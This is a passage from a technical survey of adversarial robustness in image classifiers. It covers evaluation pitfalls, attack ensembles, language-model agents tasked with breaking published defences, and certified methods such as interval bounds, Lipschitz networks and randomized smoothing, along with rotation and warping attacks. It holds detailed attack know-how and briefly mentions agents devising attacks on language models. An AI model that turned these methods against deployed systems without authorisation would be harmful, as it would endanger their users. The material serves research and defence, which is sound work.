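Croce and colleagues argue that these features usually make gradient attacks harder without making a model much more robust, so a fixed attack would give unreliable scores. The leaderboard's rules exclude thermometer encoding, random resizing, Defense-GAN, diffusion purifiers, and Habibi and colleagues' oscillator network, so a defence's absence is not evidence that it is weak. The rules make the remaining scores easier to compare, but most of the defences left are versions of adversarial training.

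Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and the leaderboard then ranks the model by the lower score. MeanSparse's listed score comes from Auto-PGD with BPDA, which produced a lower figure than AutoAttack. MeanSparse removes small variations in a trained network's activations, which flattens part of the function that an attacker needs to differentiate. The unmodified network scores slightly higher than MeanSparse's listed score, so the stronger attack eliminated the apparent improvement.

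Designers can also tune their defences to a fixed public test, even unintentionally. If they keep whichever version scores best under AutoAttack, they will favour versions on which AutoAttack works badly, even if they never intend to mask gradients. Suppose 20 versions of a network have the same true robust accuracy, and AutoAttack's overestimate varies between them with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The version with the highest score will then be about 1.9 points above the average, a larger gain than many published improvements.

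### Differences between implementations

A good attack can fail if its code is poor. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. AttackBench gives every attack the same number of queries, counting forward and backward passes, and records the best perturbation it finds during the run. Many libraries return the last one instead, which may be worse.

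AttackBench plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget and measures the area under the curve. A stronger attack leaves a smaller area. Taking the best result from any attack on each image gives the lowest known curve. An attack's optimality is

$$\frac{A_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{A_0 - A_{\text{best}}}$$

where $A_0$ is the area if accuracy never fell below its clean value. The areas stop at the budget where the lowest known curve reaches zero.

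On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD had an optimality of 90.9% in the AdvLib software library and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). Suppose a network has 90% clean accuracy and its lowest known accuracy curve averages 40% over the range of budgets. An attack with 90.9% optimality would give an average accuracy of about 45%, and one with 26% optimality would give 77%. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the loss function and the number of restarts, so naming the attack is not enough to show that an evaluation was sound.

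### Testing whole curves with attack ensembles

AutoAttack does not measure how much further a better attack could lower the score. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Adversarial Frontiers* with a pool of minimum-norm attacks, which cover every budget at once. Their algorithm built ensembles by starting with no attacks and repeatedly giving more queries to whichever attack raised average optimality most per additional query. They used 17 robust networks to build the ensembles and 13 others to test them, with 1,000 images for each network and norm.

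The table compares their largest ensembles, which use up to 12,000 queries per image, with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out networks.

| Norm | At least as strong over the whole curve | At least as strong at the standard budget | Average robust accuracy at the standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

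The comparison at the standard budget is more trustworthy than the one across budgets. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues had to estimate its curve by drawing straight lines between ten measured points. The best curve, which they used to score both AutoAttack and the ensembles, also came from the same pool as the ensembles. At the standard ℓ∞ budget, AutoAttack and the ensembles almost tie, which suggests that AutoAttack is already close to the strongest known gradient attacks on ordinary adversarially trained networks.

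AutoAttack leaves more room for stronger attacks when the test norm differs from the training norm. Across the 30 networks, the ensembles improved on AutoAttack's ℓ2 scores only for networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The largest gap was on an ImageNet network, where robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 3 was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. On the eight networks trained against other norms, or against several at once, the two methods' scores differed by at most 0.1 percentage points.

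Rankings also depend on the perturbation budget. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places as the budget varied. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of networks change order above the standard budget, so most of the movement probably comes at smaller budgets, where the ranking approaches the ranking by clean accuracy. Changing the norm had a larger effect. The network that ranked first on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ was in the bottom half under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2.

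To save computation, Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, because more queries can only lower the new defence's curve. But the established defence's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack could lower it below the new one. The shortcut is safe only if the 12,000-query estimate is close to the true curve, which is doubtful for defences that mask gradients because the pool contains no black-box attacks.

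### Attacks written by language models

A fixed suite cannot adapt to a new defence, but an AI agent might. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this by giving language-model agents the code of published defences and asking for 1,000 adversarial images for each. An attack succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 simplified versions written as exercises.

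The agents worked in four stages. They had to run the defence correctly, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM and then extend the attack to PGD. The best agent on real code in March 2025 used Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Stage | Defences that reached it, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Working forward pass | 31 |
| Differentiable version | 22 |
| Working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Successful PGD attack | 11 |

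More than half of the defences survived because the agent never obtained a gradient, so their survival is not evidence of robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Other failures had more to do with the real difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction. When an obfuscated gradient led PGD in the wrong direction, the agent never found the correct fix.

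The 11 successes are 21% of the real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke fewer of them but more of the exercises, so success on tidy code was a poor predictor of success on real code.

Scores rose within months. In the July version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and that an ensemble of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. These scores, too, predate much more capable models.

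More recent work gives agents existing attacks to build on. *ARMOR* (Lee, Korgialas and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to tune and blend three attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's. It chooses among the results by the model's confidence and by structural similarity to the original image, so its success rates are not directly comparable with robust accuracy at a fixed norm budget. In *Claudini* (2026), agents started from more than 30 published methods and devised new algorithms that outperformed them. Those algorithms attack language models, but the same procedure could work for image classifiers, where a program can check each adversarial example by measuring the perturbation and running the model.

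## Certified robustness

Almost every score so far has come from an attack that someone could improve. A certificate is a proof that no permitted perturbation changes the model's answer for a particular input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a method finds such a proof. Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy. A proof method gives a lower bound, because it can fail on an input that really is robust:

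$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{true robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}$$

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) measured both bounds for two networks with the same seven-layer architecture, on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
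| Training for certification | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The second network's true robust accuracy lies within a range of less than one percentage point, while the first network's could be anywhere from about zero to 41.99%. The lower bound of about zero is extrapolated from ten images, none of which the verifier could prove robust within 1,000 seconds. A missing certificate is therefore weak evidence that a network is vulnerable.

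### Interval bounds

The simplest proof method, interval bound propagation, tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could take. It starts with a box in which every input value can vary by ε in either direction. A linear layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ turns a box with centre $c$ and half-widths $r$ into one with

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) sets out. For a single unit, the half-width is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, the same quantity as in the derivation of FGSM. A ReLU never falls as its input rises, so the method simply applies it to both ends of each range.

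Suppose an image has two values, 0.6 and 0.4, and ε is 0.1. A small network computes $u_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $u_2 = x_1 - x_2$, applies a ReLU to each, and gives the correct class a lead of $u_1 - 2u_2 - 0.1$ over the other class. On the original image, the lead is 0.5. Over the box, $u_1$ ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and $u_2$ from 0 to 0.4. The ReLUs leave both ranges unchanged. The lowest possible lead appears to be 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.1 = −0.1, so the method cannot certify the image.

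But the image is robust, because the lowest lead an attacker can achieve is 0.1, at (0.7, 0.3). The interval calculation combined the lowest $u_1$, which requires $x_1$ to be 0.5, with the highest $u_2$, which requires $x_1$ to be 0.7. Intervals ignore such dependencies between units, and the resulting error grows with network depth.

### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

A tighter method bounds each unit by linear functions of the input. In the example, both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged throughout the box, so the lead is exactly $-x_1 + 3x_2 - 0.1$. Its minimum over the box is 0.1, which proves that the image is robust.

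Difficulties arise when the input $z$ to a ReLU can be either negative or positive. If $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the verifier can use a straight line as an upper bound:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

For inputs between −0.2 and 0.6, the line that bounds the ReLU from above gives 0.15 at $z = 0$, where the ReLU's output is 0. A verifier that relies on such relaxations is incomplete, meaning it may return "unknown" for a robust image.

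Branch-and-bound removes the error by splitting the problem into two cases, $z \ge 0$ and $z \le 0$, because the ReLU is linear in each. The verifier discards any case in which the correct class always has the highest score, and splits the remaining cases on another unit. With enough time it finds either a proof or an adversarial example, but 30 undecided units can require over a billion cases. The verifier that Melis and colleagues used, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound so it needs fewer splits.

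### Training for a proof

Even good verifiers work well only on networks that are easy to analyse. Adversarial training minimises the loss that an attack finds, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training can instead minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss, computed from interval bounds. Training with tighter linear bounds has given worse results than training with crude intervals, possibly because the tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

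Interval training alone restricts the network so much that it loses a lot of clean accuracy. Recent methods therefore mix the two losses:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}$$

The mixture isn't a valid bound, but it needn't be, because the verifier checks the finished network separately. For the attack term, Melis and colleagues train the network to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as an adversarially trained teacher gives on clean ones. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, their certified accuracy was 65.08%, compared with 55.99% for interval training alone. At 8/255, the improvement was only from 35.28% to 35.84%.

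### Lipschitz networks

Another approach is to limit how fast the network's outputs can change. A network is $L$-Lipschitz if its outputs never move more than $L$ times as far as its input. If the logits are $z_i$ and the predicted class is $y$, no ℓ2 change up to the following size can alter the prediction:

$$R = \frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because a perturbation can lower one logit while raising another. With logits of 3 and 2 and $L = 1$, the certified radius is 0.71. Once $L$ is known, computing the certificate takes only one pass through the network.

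Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid $L$ for the whole network, but it is often too large to be useful. Ten layers that can each double a distance give $L = 1{,}024$. A large gap between logits does not by itself guarantee robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary ResNet-56 has a logit gap of 10.2, but a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.07 removes it. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

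Most designs use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve ℓ2 distances exactly. A training penalty makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal. To guarantee exact orthogonality, designers can compute each matrix from unconstrained parameters with a formula whose result is always orthogonal, or restrict every training update to orthogonal matrices. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, penalised violations of the Lipschitz limit only at random points near the training images, so they describe their networks' robustness as empirical rather than certified.

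*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) restricted the updates and scaled the approach to two billion parameters. It replaced convolutions with shifts that move some features by one position, which also preserves distances. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, so transformers have not achieved comparable certificates.

Other designs limit changes in ℓ∞. One of them, SortNet, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, well above the best ReLU network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) excludes this setting from its comparison of ReLU methods because Lipschitz-based methods do much better there.

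### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided analysing the network at all. Their smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the image and returns the class that an ordinary base classifier is most likely to choose. Suppose the base classifier chooses the top class with probability at least $p_A$ and any other class with probability at most $p_B$. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every change with ℓ2 length below

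$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with 90% probability. Since $p_B$ cannot exceed $1 - p_A$, we can use the simpler $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With σ = 0.5 and $p_A$ = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64.

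The proof considers every base classifier that would choose the top class with probability $p_A$ on noisy copies of the original image. The worst of these has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's change δ. After the change, it chooses the top class with probability

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, a change of length 0.4 lowers this probability from 90% to 68%, and a change of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the prediction can change to another class. The formula is also tight, meaning that nobody can prove a larger radius from the probabilities alone, because the base classifier might be this worst case.

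An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 guarantees a much smaller ℓ∞ radius. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by $t$ produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of $55.4t$, so the certificate covers such changes only up to about 3/255. Covering the standard 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, which at σ = 0.5 requires $p_A$ to be about 99.97%.

Cohen and colleagues have to estimate $p_A$, so they use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. Even if the classifier assigns all 100,000 copies to that class, the bound on $p_A$ is about 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. More noise allows larger radii but obscures more of the image. On ImageNet, noise of σ = 0.25 gave 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 and 67% clean accuracy. With σ = 1, certified accuracy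 was 12% at a radius of 3, and clean accuracy fell to 44%.

The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the classifier can include a denoiser. Nicholas Carlini and others showed in 2022 that one step of a diffusion model, followed by a pretrained classifier, works well. Diffusion purification uses much the same components, and its claimed robustness fell sharply under better attacks, but here the theorem guarantees the result of the vote.

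Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, pointed out that the denoiser's errors produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on. They searched for noise that made the denoised images hard to classify, then trained the classifier on those images. On 100 ImageNet images, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 was 64%, compared with 59% for ordinary fine-tuning, a difference of only five images.

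### Certified and attack-based scores

The table gives leading certified results from the 2025 and 2026 papers, including results for earlier methods that still lead those papers' comparisons. Unlike smoothing, a deterministic proof has no risk of sampling error.

| Dataset and budget | Method | Proof | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | deterministic | 79.21% | 65.08% |
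| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | SortNet | deterministic | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | LipNeXt | deterministic | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | SmoothAdv | smoothing | 80.1% | 63.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 36/255 | LipNeXt | deterministic | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | LipNeXt | deterministic | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | smoothing | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 2 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | smoothing | 68% | 40% |

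SmoothAdv, a 2019 method, trains the base classifier on attacks against the smoothed one.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy is almost 35 percentage points below the best attack-based score, Wu and colleagues' 74.97%. Most of this gap comes from accuracy lost in making the network provable, rather than from slack in the proofs. SortNet's clean accuracy is only 54.84%, so it would still be 20 points behind even with a perfect verifier.

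Scale also matters, because the record attack-based models are far larger and trained on vast numbers of generated images. The adversarially trained seven-layer network at the start of this section kept 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than two points above SortNet's certified score. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the gap disappears at this smaller scale. The certified network of Melis and colleagues has a proven accuracy of 93.98%, while AutoAttack reduces its adversarially trained teacher to 93.83%, so the certified network must be more robust on that test set.

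Lipschitz networks benefit from scale. Adding generated images to the training data raised the certified accuracy of a 256-million-parameter LipNeXt network on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 79.2% at a radius of 36/255. On 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% at a radius of 1. Making it four times as deep, from 32 layers to 128, added only 0.6 points.

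On ImageNet at an ℓ2 budget of 2, randomized smoothing certifies 40% accuracy, while AdvXL's largest model reaches 70.4% accuracy under attack. Current smoothing certificates cannot cover the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, which would require an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. Even with a noise level of σ = 1 and 100,000 unanimous votes, the certified radius is only 3.8.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate for one norm can be of little use against attacks in another. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) describes a Lipschitz network with 70.6% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 21.0%. If every input value changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 certificate covers changes of only up to about 0.65/255. Rotations need separate certificates. A proof that the prediction stays the same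 is also undesirable if a permitted change alters the correct class, because the prediction should then change too.

Certified accuracy is an average over test images, but each certificate covers only one input, so a new image needs its own. A user can compute a certificate without knowing the correct label, but it shows only that the prediction is stable. If the prediction is wrong, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the ball. A small test set also makes certified accuracy imprecise. With 100 images, a certified accuracy of 64% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 54% to 73%.

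The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in one published certifier that let it certify 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, even though the model had adversarial examples inside that radius. They also warn that a common way of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below. An estimate that is 1% too low in each of 32 layers makes the certified radius about 38% too large.

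Formally verifying the certifier's code can rule out rounding errors. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports 83.65% certified accuracy on pictures of clothing at a radius of 0.25, within 0.05 percentage points of the unverified program's result. Such errors may therefore matter little for typical scores on small networks, though someone may still be able to build a model that exploits them.

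Inference time depends on the method. Certifying one image with smoothing took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, using a single 2018 graphics card. Predicting from 100 noisy copies without a certificate took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can force more abstentions by moving an image towards a tie, even within the certified radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) proposes a faster version and tests it on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer. Lipschitz networks need only one pass per image, but on ImageNet at a radius of 1 they certify about a third as many images as smoothing does.

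## Rotations and translations

Small rotations and shifts rarely change what a person sees in a photograph, but most of them move the image outside the norm ball, so attacks and certificates based on ℓp norms don't cover them. In *Manitest*, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) showed that such changes could fool classifiers of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) then studied how to find the worst rotation and shift for each image and how to defend against them.

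### The permitted transformations

In Engstrom and colleagues' threat model, the attacker rotates the image by an angle θ around its centre, then shifts it by δu pixels horizontally and δv pixels vertically. A pixel at position $(u, v)$, measured from the centre, moves to $(u', v')$, where

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v$$

A rotation of θ = 30° with shifts of δu = 3 and δv = −2 moves a pixel at (10, 0) to (11.66, 3). New positions rarely fall on the pixel grid, so the software uses bilinear interpolation, which computes each new value as a weighted average of the four nearest original pixels. An attacker can therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the angle and the two shifts.

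The limits are 30° in either direction for rotations and roughly 10% of the image's width for translations, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. Black pixels fill the empty space at the edges.

### Gradient search and grid search

Engstrom and colleagues compared three attacks:

- The gradient attack starts from a random transformation and takes 200 steps of PGD on the three parameters. Each step is 1% of a parameter's range.
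- The grid attack tries every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 transformations in all. The angles are 2° apart.
- The worst-of-10 attack draws ten random transformations and keeps the one on which the model does worst.

Only the gradient attack needs access to the model's internals. The table gives the accuracy of networks with ordinary training.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
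|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random transformation | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a gradient attack with 200 steps reduced accuracy about as much as one random transformation. For an ImageNet network trained with randomly rotated and shifted images, the attack did not reduce accuracy, which was 66.05% under attack and 65.96% on clean images.

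Engstrom and colleagues explain this by plotting the loss against the angle and the horizontal shift. The surface has many local maxima with low loss, and on MNIST it has large flat regions where the gradient is little help. In the ℓ∞ ball, by contrast, PGD reached maxima with similar losses from almost any starting point.

Suppose the loss has five equally wide peaks between −30° and 30°, and only one is high enough to cause a mistake. A gradient search from a random angle climbs that peak 20% of the time. A grid with a point every 2° tests each peak about six times. Grid search is practical here only because rotations and translations have few parameters, whereas a norm ball contains far too many images to try.

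The worst-of-10 results also show that the errors are spread unevenly over the images. A random transformation left 60.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10. If every image were equally fragile and the draws were independent, only 0.7% of images would be classified correctly under all ten draws, but 20.13% were. Some images fail under a large share of transformations, and others only under a few that random sampling tends to miss.

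Rotations reduced accuracy more than shifts did on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 24.71% when the grid contained only rotations and 66.17% when it contained only shifts. With both it was 2.80%, so the model classified about 22% of test images correctly under every rotation in the grid but not when the attacker could also shift them.

The 775-point grid can also miss mistakes between its points. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) compared it with a grid of 7,500 transformations on three CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist spatial attacks. Accuracy was 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points lower on the finer grid. The 775-point grid therefore gives a fairly tight upper bound on robust accuracy, at least for networks like these.

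### Lost borders and black corners

Rotations and shifts push part of the image out of the frame, which could explain the errors without any weakness in the network. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole image in view, and trained new networks on the enlarged images. The grid still reduced accuracy to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is less than half the accuracy without the border, so lost content can't be the main cause.

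The black corners are not the main cause of the drop in accuracy. When Engstrom and colleagues filled the empty space with a mirror image of the picture, a grid search over rotations and translations still reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 5.37%.

The fill did matter for networks trained on rotated and shifted images. A network trained with only black fill scored 59.87% under a grid attack with black fill and 40.55% with mirrored fill. A network trained with both scored 56.95% and 52.60%, respectively. Part of what the first network learned was evidently specific to the border's appearance.

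### Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks

Training against ℓ∞ attacks gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts. On MNIST, the grid reduced the ℓ∞-trained network to 1.20% accuracy and the ordinary network to 26.02%. Most of the extra damage came from shifts. With shifts alone, the ℓ∞-trained network scored 34.13% and the ordinary one 89.80%, while their scores under rotations alone were almost equal. On CIFAR-10, the full grid reduced the ℓ∞-trained network to 6.02% and the ordinary one to 2.80%.

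An evaluation that relied on gradients would have ranked both pairs the wrong way round:

| Network | Gradient attack | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 79.84% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞-trained | 81.23% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 62.69% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained | 33.24% | 6.02% |

The gradient attack was much more effective on the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network than on the ordinary one. Perhaps ℓ∞ training also smooths the loss along rotations and translations, which would make it easier to increase by gradient ascent without making the network much more robust to them.

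Engstrom and colleagues also combined the two types of attack by running PGD on the pixel values of rotated and shifted images. The combination lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of the separate drops. For example, if PGD alone lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points and the spatial attack alone by 30, together they would lower it by about 50. If both attacks had worked only on the same fragile images, the combination would have lowered accuracy little more than the stronger attack alone.

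### Smallest transformations and smooth distortions

Engstrom and colleagues set limits on rotation and translation, then searched within them for a transformation that the model misclassifies. Fawzi and Frossard had earlier searched for the smallest transformation that changes the predicted label, much as a minimum-norm attack does for pixel changes. Finding the smallest transformation requires a way to compare, say, a 5° rotation with a two-pixel shift.

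The ℓ2 distance between the original and the transformed image is a poor measure of the size of a transformation. If one bright pixel moves on a black background, the distance is √2 whether it moves one place or ten. Fawzi and Frossard therefore transformed the image gradually and added up the ℓ2 distances between successive versions, so that a ten-place move counts ten times as much as a one-place move. Their robustness score is the smallest such total that changes the label, divided by the ℓ2 norm of the image and averaged over many images.

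On MNIST, they compared a convolutional network with a classifier based on the scattering transform, a fixed set of filters designed to be stable under small deformations. The two had almost the same error rates, 0.7% and 0.8%, but their robustness scores for shifts were 1.7 and 2.1. Clean accuracy was a poor guide to this kind of robustness. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a two-layer network lowered the error rate only from 25.0% to 22.7% but raised the robustness score considerably. Even so, for images with average or lower scores, the altered picture was hard to tell from the original.

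These scores may be too high, because the search tried angles only every 9°. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017) used the same kind of measure. Because its search follows gradients, Engstrom and colleagues question how close it comes to the smallest transformation.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, let every pixel move separately. For each pixel $p$ of the new image, the attack chooses a displacement $(\Delta u_p, \Delta v_p)$ and takes the value found at that distance in the original. It minimises

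$$L_{\text{adv}} + \tau \sum_p \sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p - \Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p - \Delta v_q)^2}$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the Carlini–Wagner loss for a chosen wrong class and $N(p)$ contains the neighbours of $p$. The second term is zero when the whole image shifts together, and grows when neighbouring pixels move differently. The result is a smooth warp, concentrated around the edges of the main object.

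Xiao and colleagues' warping attack follows gradients, and it succeeded on 99.56% of images against an ordinary ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. This fits Engstrom and colleagues' view that gradients fail on rotations because rotations have so few parameters. A warp of a CIFAR-10 image has 2,048 parameters, so a search that is stuck in one direction can usually make progress in another. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the warping attack penalises large distortions without setting a hard limit.

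The warps succeeded 49.19% of the time against a ResNet-32 trained on PGD examples, compared with 22.8% for FGSM and 21.4% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. We can't convert the 49.19% into a robust accuracy because the warps had no size limit. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) restricts the displacements to a permitted set, as in an ordinary threat model, and trains networks against warps and pixel changes together.

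Xiao and colleagues also showed pairs of images to 93 people for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. Participants chose the warped image over the original in 47% of trials, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

### Training and voting

The simplest defence is augmentation, or training on randomly rotated and shifted images. Engstrom and colleagues also adapted the min–max approach of adversarial training. The gradient attack was too weak for this and grid search was too slow, so they drew ten random transformations of each training image and trained on the one with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as ordinary training.

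Their other defence changes only how the network makes predictions. It applies several random transformations to the input, each with a rotation of up to 15° and shifts of up to 5% of the image's width, and returns the network's most common answer. The table gives accuracy under the grid attack. The angle in brackets is the largest rotation used in training, and 30° is also the attacker's limit.

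| Training | Vote | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |
| Ordinary | yes | 18.80% | 7.85% | 40.21% |
| Augmentation (30°) | no | 95.79% | 58.90% | 32.90% |
| Augmentation (30°) | yes | 95.32% | 69.65% | 44.46% |
| Worst-of-10 (30°) | no | 97.32% | 69.17% | 52.76% |
| Worst-of-10 (30°) | yes | 96.95% | 77.33% | 56.45% |
| Worst-of-10 (40°) | no | 97.88% | 71.15% | 50.23% |
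| Worst-of-10 (40°) | yes | 98.47% | 81.52% | 56.23% |

Augmentation raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 2.8% to 58.9%, and worst-of-10 training and voting together added another 23 percentage points. On ImageNet, augmentation added only 1.5 points. The introduction to "Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness" describes the gain from augmentation as marginal on both datasets, which is true only of ImageNet.

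On ImageNet, augmentation also lowered clean accuracy from 75.96% to 65.96%. Worst-of-10 training kept clean accuracy at 76.14% and was much more robust. The best combination of defences reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

Voting alone made the ordinary MNIST network worse. If the attacker has rotated a digit by 30°, voting may rotate it further, to 45°, well beyond any rotation in the training data. The other MNIST results fit this explanation. Voting slightly lowered accuracy for both networks trained with rotations up to 30° and raised it for both networks trained with rotations up to 40°.

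It is unclear whether the grid attack took the vote into account. Engstrom and colleagues say that their defences work against adaptive attackers, but they don't describe how they searched against the vote. A properly adaptive attacker would run the whole vote at each of the 775 grid points and keep a transformation on which the majority is wrong. An attacker who searched against the plain network and then submitted the worst transformation to the vote would have a harder task, so the measured accuracy would be too high. The drop on MNIST is weak evidence for an adaptive search, because a vote tested at 775 points has many more chances to fail than one tested once. The figures for worst-of-10 training without a vote don't have this problem.

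### Penalising changed predictions

Yang and colleagues improved on worst-of-10 training by adding a penalty when the network's predictions change under the transformation. If $x'$ is the transformed image and $p$ the network's list of class probabilities, the training loss is

$$L(x', y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x)\big)$$

This method resembles TRADES, but uses rotations and shifts instead of pixel changes. The penalty raised accuracy under the grid attack from 71.17% to 77.47% on CIFAR-10 and from 90.35% to 92.71% on street-view house numbers. Yang and colleagues chose λ using test-set results, which probably inflates the gains slightly.

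Gradient search was useful for training even though it was a weak attack. Training with five gradient steps per image and a similar penalty gave 78.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the best result in the main comparison. For a network trained with gradient search and no penalty, accuracy was 89.87% under the gradient attack but 69.74% under the grid attack. As in PGD training, new random starts in each epoch may make up for a weak search.

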